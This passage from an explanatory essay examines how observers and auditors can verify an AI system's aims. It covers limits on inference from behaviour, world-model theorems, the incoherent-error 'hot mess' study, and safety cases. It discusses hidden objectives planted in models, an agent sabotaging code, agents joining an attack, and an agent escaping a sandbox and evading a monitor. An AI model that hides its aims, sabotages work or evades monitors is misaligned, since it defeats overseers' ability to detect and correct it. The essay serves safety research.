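The rule also shows how much experience the observers would need. Let *q* be the share of hospital patients whose blood pressure is already under control. Among these patients, B works every time and A works half the time. The condition becomes *q* > 0.5*q* + 1 − *q*, or *q* > 2/3. If more than two-thirds of the hospital's patients resembled those in the new setting, the observers could predict the AI's choice. If B's advantage among those patients were only ten percentage points, the share would have to be above about 91%.

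Bellot and colleagues then weaken their assumptions. If the observers know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, they cannot rule out any decision. The limits also widen if the AI pursues only a proxy for what the observers measure. Suppose that when the medical measure shows that a patient is healthy, the AI's proxy agrees at least 90% of the time. The AI could then rate B as much as 0.64 below A, instead of 0.4. If the observers know nothing about how the proxy relates to the measure, they can infer nothing about the AI's choice in the new setting from its past behaviour.

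They also show that an AI's behaviour can never reveal whether it is fair in the sense that, by its own model, a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Similarly, in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage story, counting rejections revealed the discrimination but not its cause.

These limits apply to people who only observe an AI. An auditor can create new situations, as the investigator in AuditBench did, and Bellot and colleagues show that observing an AI in several settings narrows the range of choices it might make. A hospital could try the second drug on a few patients first. But nobody can test an AI in a setting they have not imagined, which is why Bostrom and Yudkowsky turned to aims. The example also shows that verifying an AI's aim may not be enough, because two AIs with the same aim can make opposite choices if their beliefs about the world differ.

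### Is there anything inside to inspect?

Those beliefs could not be found if a capable system worked by habit alone, with no model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed one into it. Here a model means the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and the action taken.

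The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, a robot might have a button that opens a door 70% of the time. Someone asks it to choose between two goals for its next ten presses, either that the door opens more than five times or that it opens five times or fewer. A competent robot will choose the first. The person then raises the number. At six, the robot should still choose the higher range, and at seven it should switch to the lower one. Its choices therefore show, without anyone examining the robot's internals, that the door opens roughly seven times in ten.

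More steps allow a more precise estimate. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If the true probability of some result is *P*, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a result with a probability of one half, an agent that does at least 90% as well as the best possible one gives an error of at most 0.11 if it can handle goals of 51 steps. At 501 steps, the error is at most 0.03.

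The theorem applies only to agents that do reasonably well on every goal the procedure uses. Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on agents that did not meet this condition, in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

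Agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly without containing any information about how its world works. Their main result covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, which excludes most of the real world. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to remove this restriction.

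Bostrom and Yudkowsky's approach requires a system that works out the consequences of its own actions. According to the theorem by Richens and colleagues, an agent that can pursue many long goals at least has a model with the information it would need for this. They note that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem doesn't cover which goals the agent would pursue if left to itself. The person questioning the robot sets its goals and learns about the door, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective has to discover the agent's own goals. An agent that is hiding something may not choose honestly between the goals it is offered. Knowledge of the world is useful for almost any goal, so finding an excellent world model in an agent is no evidence that it is safe.

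### What if a model has no stable aim?

Auditors who look for a hidden objective assume that the model has one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption by asking whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal.

To measure this, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

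error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, or how far its average result is from the correct one, and variance is the random part, or how much its results differ from run to run. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

For example, suppose a model's code passes a test with probability *p*. The average error is 1 − *p*, which divides into a consistent part, (1 − *p*)², and a random part, *p*(1 − *p*). A model that always passes one half of a set of tests and always fails the other has an average error of 0.5, all of it consistent. A model that passes each test half the time has the same average error, but half of it is random.

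The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every case, the random share of the error grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same task were also more random than shorter ones, although they succeeded about as often, so the pattern isn't explained by harder tasks taking longer alone.

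The random share of the models' errors fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, consistent error fell faster than random error. The networks seemed to learn the right goal before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

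Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This goes further than their evidence, because all their main tasks had a correct answer and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They acknowledge that consistent error could come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. OpenAI found that it had rewarded the wrong thing in training the model behind most of the July 2026 attack. That attack also does not look like random error, since hundreds of agents joined the same break-in.

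Their measure also counts much of an agent's error as random if the agent consistently sabotages code but breaks a different test each time. And the random share can be high because a model is good. In the formula above, a model that passes each test 99% of the time has an error of 1%, and 99% of that error is random. This is a reason not to treat a high random share as a sign of danger, though it doesn't explain the results for longer attempts, which were about as successful as the shorter ones.

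The study still suggests that auditors need to test a model more than once, since its aim may vary from run to run. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code answered normally most of the time, so an auditor who asked it a single question would probably have found nothing wrong. An auditor would learn more by measuring how often the problem appears over many runs and kinds of task.

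Random errors also need a different remedy. Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing the bias. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from one of the OpenAI models, the random error fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. This works for a science question, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

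### Safety cases

Since no audit comes close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's standard, developers have begun to combine several kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how to apply safety cases to the most advanced AI systems. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. It requires less than proof, because "acceptably safe" allows some risk and the argument covers only the stated context.

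A safety case for a coding agent might make three claims: an audit found no sign that the agent aims to attack other systems, its sandbox will probably hold if it tries, and a monitor will probably raise the alarm in time if the sandbox fails. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has this aim despite the audit, a 2% chance that the sandbox fails if it tries to attack, and a 10% chance that the monitor misses an escape. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 10,000. But an agent able to escape the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses every escape, the chance is 1 in 1,000.

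OpenAI's recent measures mostly strengthen the second and third parts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on those failures. Before restoring limited access, it also improved the model's alignment on long tasks, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. In August 2026, OpenAI said all work involving its Astra models required its strictest security safeguards, and that much of this work would stay paused until it met them.

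The company also wants the law to require some safety measures, and *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls on Congress to adopt mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities. Such rules could identify the models that need the strictest safeguards, but a capability test would not show those models' objectives.

Better containment and monitoring can make an agent safer even if nobody knows its aim, so they are a good place to start, but they do not verify the aim. Monitoring records what an agent does, and Bellot and colleagues' example shows that even a perfect record may reveal little about what the agent will do in a new setting. Evaluations based on past failures help catch the same failures again, but OpenAI's earlier evaluations missed failures that the company had not yet seen. To use an audit as evidence in a safety case, a developer would have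 to estimate how often it misses a hidden aim. For the hardest models in AuditBench, the investigator missed the planted behaviour 78% of the time.
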